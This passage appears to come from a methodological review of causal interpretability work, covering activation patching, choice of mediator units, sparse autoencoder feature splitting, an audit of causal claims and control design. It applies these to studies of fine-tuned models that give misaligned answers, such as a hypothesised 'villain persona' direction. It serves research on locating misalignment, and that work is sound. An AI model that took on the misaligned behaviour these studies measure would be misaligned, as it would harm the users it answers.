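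Counting how many answers change can also hide problems, because once patching the whole activation changes an answer, an inflated effect gives the same count as an accurate one.

In studies of misalignment, excluding incoherent answers can also make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 100 coherent answers, 20 of them misaligned. After a patch, 70 answers are incoherent, and three of the remaining 30 are misaligned. The reported rate has halved from 20% to 10%, but the patch may just have garbled most of the harmful answers. Researchers should report the share of incoherent answers and the misalignment rate over all answers in all four cells, and read a sample of the answers themselves. They should also use a second measure that doesn't rely on the same automated judge. If the two measures give very different results, the claim should name the measure,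 for example "the log-probability of a harmful answer" instead of "misalignment".

### Choosing the unit of the mediator

How easily a study can meet these conditions depends on the kind of mediator it tests. The advantages and drawbacks in this table come from Mueller and colleagues, and the last column adds how each kind of mediator affects the comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

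| Unit | Advantage | Drawback | Across two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Researchers can list and test every one | Often responds to several unrelated properties | Same location, though its role may change |
| Attention head | Few enough to test them all; moves information between tokens | Often has several roles; other heads may compensate for its removal | Same location, though its role may change |
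| Direction or subspace | Can capture a property spread over many neurons | Infinitely many candidates, so the search method may introduce errors | May rotate |
| Autoencoder feature | Needs no prior hypothesis; often easy to interpret | Imperfect reconstruction; labels can be unreliable | Depends on which model the dictionary was trained on |

Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the unit to suit the goal. Autoencoder features are a good starting point for explaining a behaviour when there is no hypothesis about how it works. Subspaces suit testing a specific hypothesis, and neurons, heads or whole layers may be enough to locate a behaviour. The claim that a villain persona carries the misalignment is a specific hypothesis, so a subspace is the natural choice. Intervening on heads or layers as well provides a check that doesn't depend on a trained direction.

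Leask and colleagues found that autoencoder features are incomplete and can be divided further. This weakens their appeal, which is that they seem to be the model's own units. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. Adding these 657 to the smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information it had missed.

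Larger dictionaries also merge features. A small dictionary might represent three colours and three shapes with six features, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger one needs only one active feature per object instead of two, and autoencoder training rewards using fewer active features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. Overall, the second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

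This is a serious problem for statements such as "feature 4,012 mediates 60% of the effect", because a dictionary of another size might divide the same effect among three features or merge it with something else. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but it gives no reason to expect a larger dictionary to solve the problem. Researchers can repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes and patch the subspace spanned by all the related features. If the joint effect is stable while the individual shares vary, only the joint effect is worth emphasizing.

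### An audit of causal claims

Researchers seldom set out such conditions formally. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement supports a causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The other four stated none. Five papers presented a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as causal evidence without separately explaining why it supported the claim.

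They then had two people code 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Again, neither coder recorded a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers treated a measure of success as causal support, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

The audit is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The result for the 30 papers adds little, because an abstract would hardly ever mention a section on assumptions. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). And a paper can test an assumption well without giving it a section, as Makelov and colleagues did.

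Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a study of fine-tuning, the last step could be as simple as reporting how much of the indirect effect remains after subtracting the effect of a control patch.

### Controls to report

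**Matched random subspaces.** A control subspace should have the same number of dimensions as the candidate and contain the same share of the activation. For an exchange, the relevant share is

average of |P(h′ − h)|² ÷ average of |h′ − h|²,

where P projects onto the subspace. For an ablation, h replaces h′ − h in both places. Researchers can draw random subspaces from the directions along which the activations vary most and keep those with a similar share. If the candidate contains more than half of the difference between the models, no subspace at right angles to it can match that share. The alternative is the scaled-up random change described earlier, which is less natural.

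Meeting the usual 5% standard takes at least about 19 random control subspaces, because a candidate that is no different from the controls has a one in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all 19.

**Held-out prompts.** A study needs three separate sets of prompts: one for finding the feature, one for choosing the layer and any intervention strengths, and one for measuring the effects. Splitting the prompts by topic is stricter than splitting them at random. For instance, if the claim is about misalignment in general, a direction found on medical questions should also work on questions about money.

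**Both directions.** A study should patch in both directions and report all four cells with their errors.

Researchers should repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds so that margins of error include the variation between training runs. If the indirect effect has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with three runs and 5 points with five. It also helps to test the feature both with the direction found in the first run and with a direction found afresh in each run. If only the fresh directions work, training uses a similar mechanism each time but represents it differently. If neither works reliably, the finding applies to a single fine-tuned model.
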